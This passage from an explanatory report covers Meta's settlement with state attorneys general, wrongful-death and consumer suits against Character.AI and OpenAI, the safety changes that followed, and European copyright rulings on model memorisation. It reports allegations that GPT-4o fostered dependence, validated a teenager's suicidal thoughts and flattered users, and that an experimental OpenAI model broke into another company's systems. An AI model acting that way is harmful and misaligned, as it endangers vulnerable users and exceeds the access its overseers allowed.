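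Meta must also train a model to find children under 13, which requires children's data. According to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture*, the states therefore gave up certain privacy claims over that data, and Meta's promise to build the model depends on that waiver.

Meta and a committee of up to six state attorney general offices will jointly choose an independent auditor. The auditor can interview staff, inspect systems, raw data and internal messages, and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but it may reject the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents, researchers and lawyers in other countries may therefore never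 see them, whereas anyone could read the tobacco files that Minnesota opened.

### Why the totals differ

Some news reports valued the settlement at about $17 billion and others at about $18 billion. PPC Land added up the amounts in the agreement's exhibits:

| Payment by Meta | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed instalments | $11.66bn |
| Settlement of older claims that Facebook shared users' data | $0.46bn |
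| States' legal costs | $0.08bn |
| **Guaranteed total** | **$12.19bn** |
| Ten contingent instalments | $5.02bn |
| **Maximum** | **$17.21bn** |

The states announced a maximum of $17.1 billion, which is close to this sum. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, but not Florida, New Mexico or Texas. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) includes that deal in its total of roughly $18 billion. Meta also uses the higher total and puts the contingent part at $5.3 billion, which probably includes some of the money for Texas.

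The guaranteed $12.19 billion equals about 19 days of Meta's advertising revenue in mid-2026, and the company has until 2035 to pay it. The time limits could cost Meta more than the payment if many teenagers reach them.

### The fear of being bound alone

A company that accepts a restriction alone may lose customers to competitors that haven't. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says that when one app restricts teenagers, "they simply move to another". The settlement addresses this by making the strictest terms, and part of the money, depend on what TikTok, YouTube and Snap do.

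| | At first | If all three rivals are bound |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across Meta's apps | 1 hour per app, 2 hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| How long the limits last | 5 years | Up to 10 years |
| Most that Meta pays | $12.2bn | $17.2bn |

A rival can become bound if it signs an equivalent agreement with the state, comes under a state or federal law that imposes the same duties, or adopts those duties voluntarily and has an independent auditor certify that it complies. It must also check ages at least as strictly as Meta does and accept outside audits for at least five years. The stricter limits begin only when all three companies have met these conditions, and they lapse if one of the companies stops meeting them.

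The states have to do more to collect the contingent money. Before Meta owes a state these payments, any of the three rivals whose annual profits exceed $10 billion must also owe that state at least as much. New Jersey, for instance, could receive about $227 million in contingent payments only if Google, which owns YouTube, owes it at least that much too. A group of states can also meet this test together. A law that imposed time limits on every app would therefore tighten Meta's limits without releasing any money. If a state never meets the conditions, Meta keeps that state's share.

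The agreement also has most-favoured-nation clauses. If Meta gives one state stricter terms, the others get them within 30 days. If a rival settles comparable claims with a state on easier terms, that state must ease Meta's terms to match. Meta therefore has less reason to fear that signing first will leave it with the worst deal, and a state has a reason not to offer easier terms to rivals such as TikTok.

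A new app could still take teenagers away from all four companies. The new-entrant clause covers apps for sharing and commenting on pictures and videos that at least 5 million American teenagers use each month, for an average of at least 30 minutes a day, over four months in a row. An app of that size must accept the same duties, or the stricter limits on Meta lapse. The clause leaves out video games, messaging apps and AI chatbots, so Meta gets no relief if teenagers leave Instagram for Character.AI.

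Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company "paying state officials a bounty to impose specific rules on its competitors". The 1998 tobacco settlement came close, because it gave states a financial reason to pass escrow laws against cigarette makers that had not signed it.

Meta may well want to pay this bounty. The contingent payments come to about $500 million a year, roughly 0.2% of its advertising revenue. Meta would gain if binding its rivals protected more revenue than it lost to the payments and its own stricter limits. Each rival has the opposite incentive, because it can pick up the teenagers Meta turns away, and any one of the three can block the stricter terms by refusing them.

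In principle, a frontier developer could promise longer safety tests on similar conditions. But American states would struggle to bind a foreign developer that publishes its models for anyone to download. If the stricter terms took effect only once every rival agreed, that developer alone could block them.

### What the rivals did next

YouTube refused to join the settlement. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube refuses to join Meta settlement on teen harms*, reported on 24 September that its chief executive, Neal Mohan, told CNN the company had already invested heavily in safety for young users and would continue to do so. Unless YouTube joins, the stricter limits can take effect only if lawmakers impose equivalent duties on it. Before approving the deal, Gonzalez Rogers had doubted that the contingent payments would ever fall due.

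TikTok settled with Alabama a day after that report, just before a trial, according to ABC News' *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026). It promised new safety features for teenagers, some of them in wording identical to Meta's. Keller found that TikTok will pay Alabama $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Meta's settlement instead rewards states for bringing in its competitors. Alabama also signed that settlement, so Meta may be able to claim TikTok's terms there if they turn out to be easier.

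The design therefore had mixed results in its first month. Meta's terms became a template for a settlement with one rival, TikTok, in one state, but TikTok was already facing a trial there and might have settled anyway. Texas was also due to take TikTok to trial in the autumn.

### Objections

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, says his state won more by going alone. He is right when the money is measured by population, since New Mexico's two awards come to about $440 per resident and New Jersey will receive at most about $79. But Meta can appeal against New Mexico's awards, while it owed the states that settled their first instalment within 30 days. Those states also avoided the risk that the Oakland jury would find for Meta, and obtained limits on the product for most American teenagers.

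Others complain that the deal leaves in place the features that keep teenagers scrolling. Jennifer King, who studies privacy at Stanford University, told Bansal and Hendrix that it doesn't address infinite scroll, the design that makes a feed endless. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law said that it relies too heavily on parents and doesn't change the default algorithms. Gonzalez Rogers was similarly concerned about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise their accounts. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, replied that hiding like counts and letting teenagers turn off the personalised feed will reduce compulsive use.

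The critics have the stronger argument about the feed. Meta may keep the personalised version as the default, so teenagers have to choose the unpersonalised one. But the time limits apply automatically and stay on if parents do nothing. The settlement mostly restricts how much teenagers use the product and changes less about how it works, though it goes further than the tobacco settlement did with cigarettes. European regulators may still act on the design itself, since the European Commission named infinite scroll and autoplay as addictive features in its preliminary findings of July 2026.

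The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the age checks. Adults will have to undergo them too, so people may lose the ability to use an account anonymously. The agreement limits the risk by requiring Meta to delete data it collects solely for age checks once it no longer needs the data, with some exceptions for data used to detect younger children. Those protections don't cover the age a user states or the result of the check.

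Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, lists further criticisms in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. Some people think Meta paid too little for a company of its size. Others say that First Amendment free-speech protections would prevent a legislature from requiring some of these changes, or that Meta has achieved "regulatory capture via litigation". Meta's consent only partly answers the free-speech objection, because the users whose speech and privacy are at stake did not agree to the changes.

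### Verdicts, evidence or new laws?

James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, attributes the settlement to the "devastating evidence" at the Oakland trial and a pending bill in California. EPIC, the privacy advocacy group, points to years of pressure from families and attorneys general, and notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research, obtained in discovery. Meta hasn't published its reasons, so outsiders have to infer them from the timing and the sums.

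The two sides had been negotiating for more than two years. They are unlikely to have written the agreement during eight days of trial, since it includes details such as error rates for age checks and a 22-minute threshold for long videos. The ideas for the terms probably came earlier, and the trial probably gave them a deadline for agreeing on how much Meta would pay.

Meta's accounts suggest that it found that price acceptable only after late July. The company expected to record a charge of about $10 billion for the settlement, and said that the forecast it gave investors in late July had not allowed for it. New Mexico's $567 million order and the opening of the Oakland trial both came between that forecast and the deal, so they may have influenced Meta's decision. But accounting rules generally let a company wait until a loss is probable before recording it, so Meta may already have been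 expecting to settle when it gave the forecast.

Meta could also use the New Mexico awards to estimate what losing elsewhere might cost. If every state and territory that signed had won as much per resident, Meta would have owed roughly $125 billion, about ten times what it guaranteed them. This estimate is crude because penalties vary by state and appeal courts might reduce them. Still, even a one-in-ten chance of such losses would have given Meta reason to settle. The Los Angeles verdict was far smaller, but it made the threat more believable by showing that a jury in Meta's home state would also blame the company.

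The effect of the testimony in Oakland is harder to judge. Meta settled the day after Mosseri testified, which fits Steyer's explanation. But TikTok settled in Los Angeles and in Alabama before any juror had heard evidence, and defendants often settle when a trial is close. An approaching verdict seems to be enough to prompt a settlement, whatever a particular witness says.

Pending laws look like the weakest of the three explanations. A California statute would also have bound TikTok and YouTube, as Meta says it wants, and the settlement doesn't stop California from passing one. Meta may have hoped that a voluntary deal would make lawmakers less eager to go further, but that is a weak reason to pay $12 billion.

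The verdicts and the imminent trial together therefore seem the most likely reason Meta settled. The evidence can't separate their effects, because New Mexico's order came only twelve days before the Oakland trial began. Families and school districts can still pursue their claims, and James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, expects that the settlement won't stop them, if that was Meta's aim.

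The states reached a settlement almost three years after filing their complaint. King expects AI developers to have less time than social media companies had to work out how to protect children, and state attorneys general have since sued OpenAI.

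## What have US lawsuits over harm to users changed at AI companies?

Character.AI and OpenAI have both added protections for teenagers and people in crisis since families began suing over chatbot deaths in October 2024. No court ordered those protections, whereas Meta limited teenagers' time on its apps under an enforceable court judgment. No jury had decided a chatbot injury case by early December 2026. Any argument that the lawsuits caused the chatbot changes therefore has to rely on dates, company statements and what other companies did without being sued.

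### The Garcia case

Megan Garcia's son killed himself less than a year after he started using Character.AI. She sued in a federal court in Florida, claiming that the app's design was defective. As Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains, the judge had to consider whether the app was a product or a service. Under the American rule of strict liability, a company can have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the company was careful. The rule generally doesn't cover services or ideas, such as the contents of a book.

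On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that the app counted as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for her claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. She let most of the claims proceed, including those against Google and Character.AI's two founders.

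In July the judge refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The companies therefore faced discovery and a trial in November 2026. But no appeals court reviewed the ruling, so judges elsewhere are free to disagree with it. Courts have differed on whether such software is a product, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

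Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026 with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, so nobody outside the deal can check whether the companies have kept any promise to change the product. The settlement also left later plaintiffs without a verdict or trial testimony to use. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month.

### The San Francisco cases

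Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco's state court in August 2025. According to their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), they allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o model made their son Adam psychologically dependent on it over several months, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed seven more suits against OpenAI, four of them over users who had died.

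These families had strong evidence before discovery began, because they could read the ChatGPT conversations on the users' devices. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) calls the messages "striking". Smokers' lawyers had nothing comparable and waited decades for the tobacco companies' files. The families' transcripts can't show what OpenAI's managers knew about the danger, however, and only the company's own documents can.

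The lawyers for the seven asked for a coordinated proceeding. On 3 February 2026 a judge granted the request and joined twelve cases from four counties as proceeding No. 5431. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) records that OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son after he talked at length with ChatGPT.

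The judge paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over. The pause stopped new motions about discovery or whether the complaints were legally sound, and it made OpenAI's own request for a pause unnecessary. The Raines had the most to lose by waiting because they had sued more than two months before the other seven plaintiffs. Many lawsuits together put more pressure on a company, but they can also delay the case closest to trial.

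By December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If Schulman agrees, the families will lose their strict liability claims but can still argue that the company was negligent. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI was legally responsible.

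Other injury cases are in federal courts, where Schulman has no authority. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, is suing OpenAI separately from her estate. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside hers, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A state court and a federal court in California may therefore both decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing. The 41 Tumbler Ridge suits are also in federal court in San Francisco.

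### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Most of the families' suits combine several legal theories, and a company would respond to each with a different kind of change.

Claims of defective design put the most pressure on companies to change their products. California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the second, the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The lawyers' petition in No. 5431 lists alleged defects in ChatGPT, including its memory for intimate details, its imitation of human empathy and its tendency to affirm users' emotions. OpenAI might have to justify each of these to a jury. Redesigning the product would be the surest way to avoid that in future cases.

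A claim for failure to warn is easier to prevent. The plaintiff argues that the company knew, or should have known, about a danger and didn't tell users. A clear notice may be enough to protect the company next time, even if the chatbot doesn't change.

Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, and it covers services as well as products. The plaintiff must also show that the company owed the injured person a duty, which is harder when a user attacks somebody else. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The Tumbler Ridge families can answer that argument better, because OpenAI had reviewed and banned the shooter's account.

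In a consumer deception case, a state compares what a company said about safety with what it knew. The state doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A company can respond by making the product safer or by making fewer claims about it, and some companies accused of false environmental claims chose to make fewer claims.

Some lawsuits accuse a company of collecting children's data without a parent's consent. Such claims encourage age checks, because a company can avoid them only if it knows which users are children. A mother and her two children filed a proposed class action of this kind against OpenAI in federal court on 13 October 2026.

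### Nine states in nine courts

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, filing in Highlands County against several of the company's entities and its chief executive, Sam Altman. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. Florida is seeking damages, the company's improper profits and a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. It is also seeking an order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). State prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's conversations with the Florida State gunman, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation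 State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's Office.

New Mexico's $375 million penalty against Meta equals that state's $5,000 maximum for each of 75,000 violations. The same number of violations would cost $750 million at Florida's $10,000 maximum.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight states share outside lawyers and that large parts of their complaints are identical. Their main claim is that OpenAI called its products safe, especially to parents, without good grounds. The states call several of its reassurances misleading, including the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and a promise, which they say OpenAI broke, to use more of its computing power for safety research. They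 also accuse OpenAI of rushing out models without enough testing and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

Suing OpenAI separately has several advantages for the states. Each attorney general enforces a different consumer protection statute, and no state's courts can hear all nine cases, so a joint suit would have needed a federal court, like the one where most states sued Meta in 2023. A state that relies only on its own law can usually stay in its own courts, and no judge can combine cases from different states' courts. OpenAI therefore has to prepare for nine possible trials.

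New Mexico's success against Meta also made this approach attractive. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer article, describes the suits as following the consumer protection strategy New Mexico used to win $942 million from Meta. The nine states suing OpenAI have about 47 million residents, a seventh of the country's population. If they all won as much per resident as New Mexico did, OpenAI would owe about $21 billion, though this estimate is as crude as the similar one for Meta.

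Sharing lawyers makes the strategy affordable because one team can do the research once and adapt the complaint to each state's statute. It also links the states' chances of winning. If a judge in Nebraska decides that OpenAI's statements about safety were too vague to deceive anyone, the company can cite that decision to the seven other judges considering nearly the same complaint.

The group suing OpenAI is small compared with the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, and all its members except Arizona's attorney general are Republicans. More states may join. In Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center called this the most significant coordinated state action yet against an AI company, though his firm is also suing OpenAI, which gives him an interest in saying so. OpenAI replied that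 it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Meta made a similar appeal when it settled.

### What the companies changed

The table lists the main changes after the first injury suit. The last column shows how deep each change went, using three levels: settings and warnings, product design, and the training and release of models.

| Announced | Change | Suit before it | Company's explanation | Where | Depth |
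|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds a suicide-helpline message and a notice after an hour's use | *Garcia*, same week | Continuing work on safety | No country limit announced | Settings |
| December 2024 | Character.AI gives teenagers a separate, more restricted model | Two Texas families, same week | Teenagers need a different experience from adults | No country limit announced | Design |
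| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | *Raine*, five weeks earlier | Families want to decide how teenagers use ChatGPT | Worldwide | Settings |
| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains ChatGPT's responses to users in distress and adds new safety tests | *Raine*, two months earlier | Better support, with advice from clinicians | Worldwide | Training and release |
| October 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Three more families, a month earlier | News reports and regulators' questions | No country limit announced | Design |
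| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages | Seven suits, two months earlier | Teenagers should get the protections meant for them | Worldwide, with the EU some weeks later | Settings |
| January 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT | Seven suits, two months earlier | Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day | Worldwide | Release |

No court ordered any of these changes. The closest a court has come so far is an April 2026 order about one user's account. A woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Her lawyer said the judge had done in less than a day what OpenAI had refused to do for months.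 OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day before she sued, as soon as it heard about the danger.

The parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off its memory or voice mode. OpenAI may also alert the parent if it sees signs that the teenager is in serious distress. The teenager has to agree to the link and can later remove it, but the parent is notified if they do. Age prediction applies more widely because parents don't have to do anything. OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18 from their behaviour, and applies the teenage restrictions when it isn't sure. An adult it misjudges can prove their age.

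OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a more protective version of its product, in August 2026. Florida had sued two months earlier. The other eight states sued after the launch, but their complaints may rest entirely on events before it, as Fortune points out. The states doubt that the new version is any safer.

### Did the lawsuits cause these changes?

The best evidence that a lawsuit caused a change would be a settlement term that required it, or an internal document in which managers gave the lawsuit as their reason. No such evidence is public for any change in the table. Companies also have a reason not to say publicly that a lawsuit prompted a change. In California, plaintiffs in a strict liability case can generally tell the jury that a company made its product safer after an injury, so such a statement might help the next family that sues.

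Without such documents, it helps to know whether the company acted sooner than it had planned, whether the change matches what the plaintiffs asked for, and whether companies not facing injury suits made the same change.

The parental controls meet the first two tests fairly well. OpenAI published a post about ChatGPT's safeguards on the day the Raines sued. It said it had planned to wait until after its next major update, but that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis made it important to speak sooner. In the post, OpenAI promised parental controls, which it released 34 days later. It also said the work was already under way, so the lawsuit may have sped up a feature that was coming anyway.

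The Raines asked the court for age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm or suicide methods, and regular audits by an independent monitor. Within five months OpenAI had introduced parental controls and a weaker form of age checking. These changes left the product much the same for adults, who make up most of its paying customers. OpenAI had not agreed to end every conversation about self-harm or suicide methods, or to accept independent audits.

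The third test weakens the case for the lawsuits, because Meta and Anthropic took steps to protect users although neither was responding to a suicide case of its own. In August 2025, after Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed "sensual" chats with children, the company began training its chatbots not to discuss suicide or romance with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide. Anthropic, whose users must be adults, described in December 2025 a system that shows crisis helplines to users who may need them, and said it was working on ways to detect minors.

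But they may have been responding to other cases. A company that sees OpenAI get sued can estimate its own chance of being next, and Meta suspended the characters days before New Mexico's trial was due to start. If fear of a suit spreads through the industry, comparing companies that were sued with companies that weren't understates the effect of the lawsuits.

Regulators and lawmakers were also active in the same months:

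| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI, with wide press coverage |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
| 11 September 2025 | The FTC orders seven companies to explain how they protect children |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots |
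| 28 October 2025 | Senators propose banning AI companions for minors |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chat for minors |

The FTC's inquiry can't have caused OpenAI to promise parental controls, because OpenAI had made the promise nine days earlier. The attorneys general wrote to the companies only a day before the Raines sued, which left little time to plan a new feature in response. Press coverage is much harder to rule out as a cause, because the lawsuit and the first major news stories about Adam Raine appeared on the same day.

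California's new law doesn't fully explain the changes companies made, since Character.AI went further than it required. The law requires companies to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. It doesn't require parental controls or stop minors from having open-ended chats. On the day he signed it, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that might have stopped such chats.

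When Character.AI explained the change, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, but not the lawsuits. Fortune linked the change to the lawsuits. By then the company had failed to get *Garcia* dismissed, and three more families had sued in September. It also said that under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, so it had little revenue to lose by removing them from the part of the app that created the most legal risk. The lawsuits probably contributed more to this decision than to any other in the table. But Character.AI is a small company that relies on companion chat, so its response is weak evidence of what a frontier developer would do.

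Many of the other possible causes of these changes were partly results of the lawsuits. Garcia spoke in favour of California's bill. The Texas attorney general opened an investigation of Character.AI after a second suit there, according to the Center for Humane Technology. If a lawsuit leads to a news story that prompts a regulator's letter, the lawsuit is part of the explanation for whatever the letter changes. The suits' total influence is therefore probably larger than their direct influence, although nobody can say by how much.

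Some changes clearly had causes other than these lawsuits. OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break in early August 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued. It later cited those reminders in its reply to the eight states. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would refer dangerous users to the police more often. It made that promise after press reports and a meeting with Canadian ministers, but before any of the victims' families had sued.

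Discovery may settle some of these questions. In September 2026, new Tumbler Ridge suits alleged that OpenAI's public relations officials overruled its safety team's recommendation to report the shooter, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. If the cases proceed, the company's emails and testimony should show who made the decision, and may show what its managers thought about the risk of being sued.

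### When a protection leads to the next lawsuit

A new safety feature can expose a company to a deception claim, because the company usually tells customers about the feature. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing OpenAI's page about parental controls with the words "Not so." Common Sense Media reported in October 2026 that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens don't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to keep minors off the chatbot until it has a safe version for them.

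This gives OpenAI reason to test its protections before advertising them, but also to say less about them. A settlement that includes an independent auditor, as Meta's does, would reduce the problem because someone outside the company would check whether the protections worked.

The death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, raises doubts about the changes OpenAI had already made. He killed himself in April 2026, after the company had launched both parental controls and age prediction. His family's suit alleges that he asked ChatGPT in late March whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that he had no history of mental illness. OpenAI may dispute the family's account at trial, but if it is accurate, the protections either didn't apply to him or didn't work. Seven months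 earlier, the Raines had requested that ChatGPT end such conversations automatically, which might have helped.

His father said the family had never worried about ChatGPT. Parents in any country are unlikely to set up parental controls if they don't see a danger.

### Effects on training and release

OpenAI's October 2025 update changed its models as well as its app. The company worked with more than 170 clinicians to retrain ChatGPT for sensitive conversations, and reported 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards. It also said it would test how future models handle psychosis, mania and emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that was more than a million people a week.

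These tests address the kind of dependence the Raines described, and OpenAI announced them two months after the couple sued. The lawsuit may well have influenced the tests. But OpenAI chose the tests and the passing scores itself, and it can change them without anyone's approval.

OpenAI had also begun to change how it released models before any family sued. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so flattering that users complained publicly, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In early May, almost four months before *Raine*, the company said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the model did well on other tests. Sycophancy is one of the main defects alleged in the San Francisco cases, but OpenAI first responded to it because users complained.

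OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 was a smaller victory for the plaintiffs than it looks, because commercial reasons are enough to explain it and software developers could still pay to use the model. All of the original San Francisco cases concern GPT-4o, and OpenAI announced its retirement a day before the hearing on coordinating them. But newer models had already replaced it for almost all users, and OpenAI had tried to retire it in August 2025, before the Raines sued, then brought it back when users protested.

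Some of the October 2026 suits also seek to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Concern about dangerous models had been growing among the states since July, when an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In August, 15 states demanded an explanation, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), and Alabama issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026). If OpenAI now changes how it tests such models, the break-in itself will be an obvious alternative explanation to the lawsuits.

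The attorneys general of Delaware and California imposed the strongest outside limit so far on OpenAI's releases, without having to sue. OpenAI began as a non-profit and wanted their agreement before it restructured. In September 2025 the attorneys general wrote to the company about safety and mentioned the suicide of a young Californian. The next month they allowed the restructuring on conditions, one of which gives a safety committee the power to stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. The *Raine* lawsuit may have made them push harder on safety, but they could insist on the condition because OpenAI needed their agreement.

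## What happens when courts disagree?

No jury has decided a chatbot injury case, so courts have had little chance to disagree about one. They have reached conflicting results on corporate carbon emissions and on copyright, and the copyright conflicts involve AI developers. In November 2025 a London court found that an image generator contained no copies of its training photographs, and a week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. American judges also disagree with each other about copyright.

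### Does a trained model contain copies?

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights. Nobody can recover most of the training material from the weights, but a model may memorise a text that appears many times in that material, such as the lyrics of a hit song.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. It argued that ChatGPT recited large parts of them in answer to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). EU law has an exception for "text and data mining", which lets companies copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them, unless the owner has opted out. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the judges applied this exception to assembling the training data,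 but not to memorising the lyrics in the model. They treated both the memorised lyrics and the lyrics ChatGPT recited as unlawful copies, and ordered OpenAI to stop, disclose information and pay damages.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy" of a work, and Getty argued that the model was one because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The judge disagreed because "an infringing copy must be a copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025), and on the evidence the model's weights had never stored Getty's pictures (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

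The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA had evidence that the model reproduced its lyrics, while Getty argued that it did not need to show that the weights contained its pictures. The outcomes might be reversed if a British songwriter had GEMA's evidence and a German photographer had Getty's. The legal questions also differed. The Munich judges applied an EU right that covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the London judge interpreted a British rule about imports.

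Getty had started with a broader claim, that Stability infringed copyright by training on its photographs. Britain's copyright statute covers only copying done in Britain. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted by the trial that it had no evidence of any training there, so it dropped the claim. The same problem defeated the Canadian authors' case against Meta a year later. Mondaq reports that the London judge had wording added to a later order to make clear that she had not ruled on training. Developers therefore can't cite her judgment as proof that training is lawful in Britain. Getty is still pursuing Stability in the United States, according to Tobitt (2025).

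Getty also dropped its claim about the pictures Stable Diffusion produced, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts in dispute. The lawsuit therefore led to a small change in the product without a ruling.

Both losing sides appealed. The High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the case raised a "pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers may differ (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in the week of 9 November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). Even if Getty wins, the ruling might affect only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion, because Stability runs the web version on servers abroad, according to Taylor Wessing (2026).

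OpenAI's appeal is before Munich's Higher Regional Court. The order bars OpenAI from storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, so the company could comply with that part by keeping its models elsewhere. It would still have to stop ChatGPT from reproducing the lyrics for users in Germany. The case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT by February 2026, so the appeal judges will be deciding whether two retired models contained copies of the lyrics. Their reasoning would still matter for newer models.

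### The EU's highest court gets a different case

The EU Court of Justice could settle the question for Germany and the other 26 member states, but not for Britain. The Munich judges saw no need to consult the Court, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025). A Hungarian court did consult it after Like Company, which runs news websites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. In April 2025 the Hungarian court sent four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

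On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, the Court's Advocate General in the case, advised it not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he also argued that training is not an "online use" of the press, which is what the publishers' special right in EU law covers. In his full opinion, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he discusses training anyway, but calls some of his views provisional. He considers that training involves copying. He also finds that the data-mining exception need not conflict with the normal ways of selling a work or unreasonably harm its owner, which points towards letting developers rely on it.

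If the Court follows his advice, it will leave the Munich question open, and another court will have to refer a new case. Even a quick reference would probably take more than a year, since this one took 19 months to reach an opinion.

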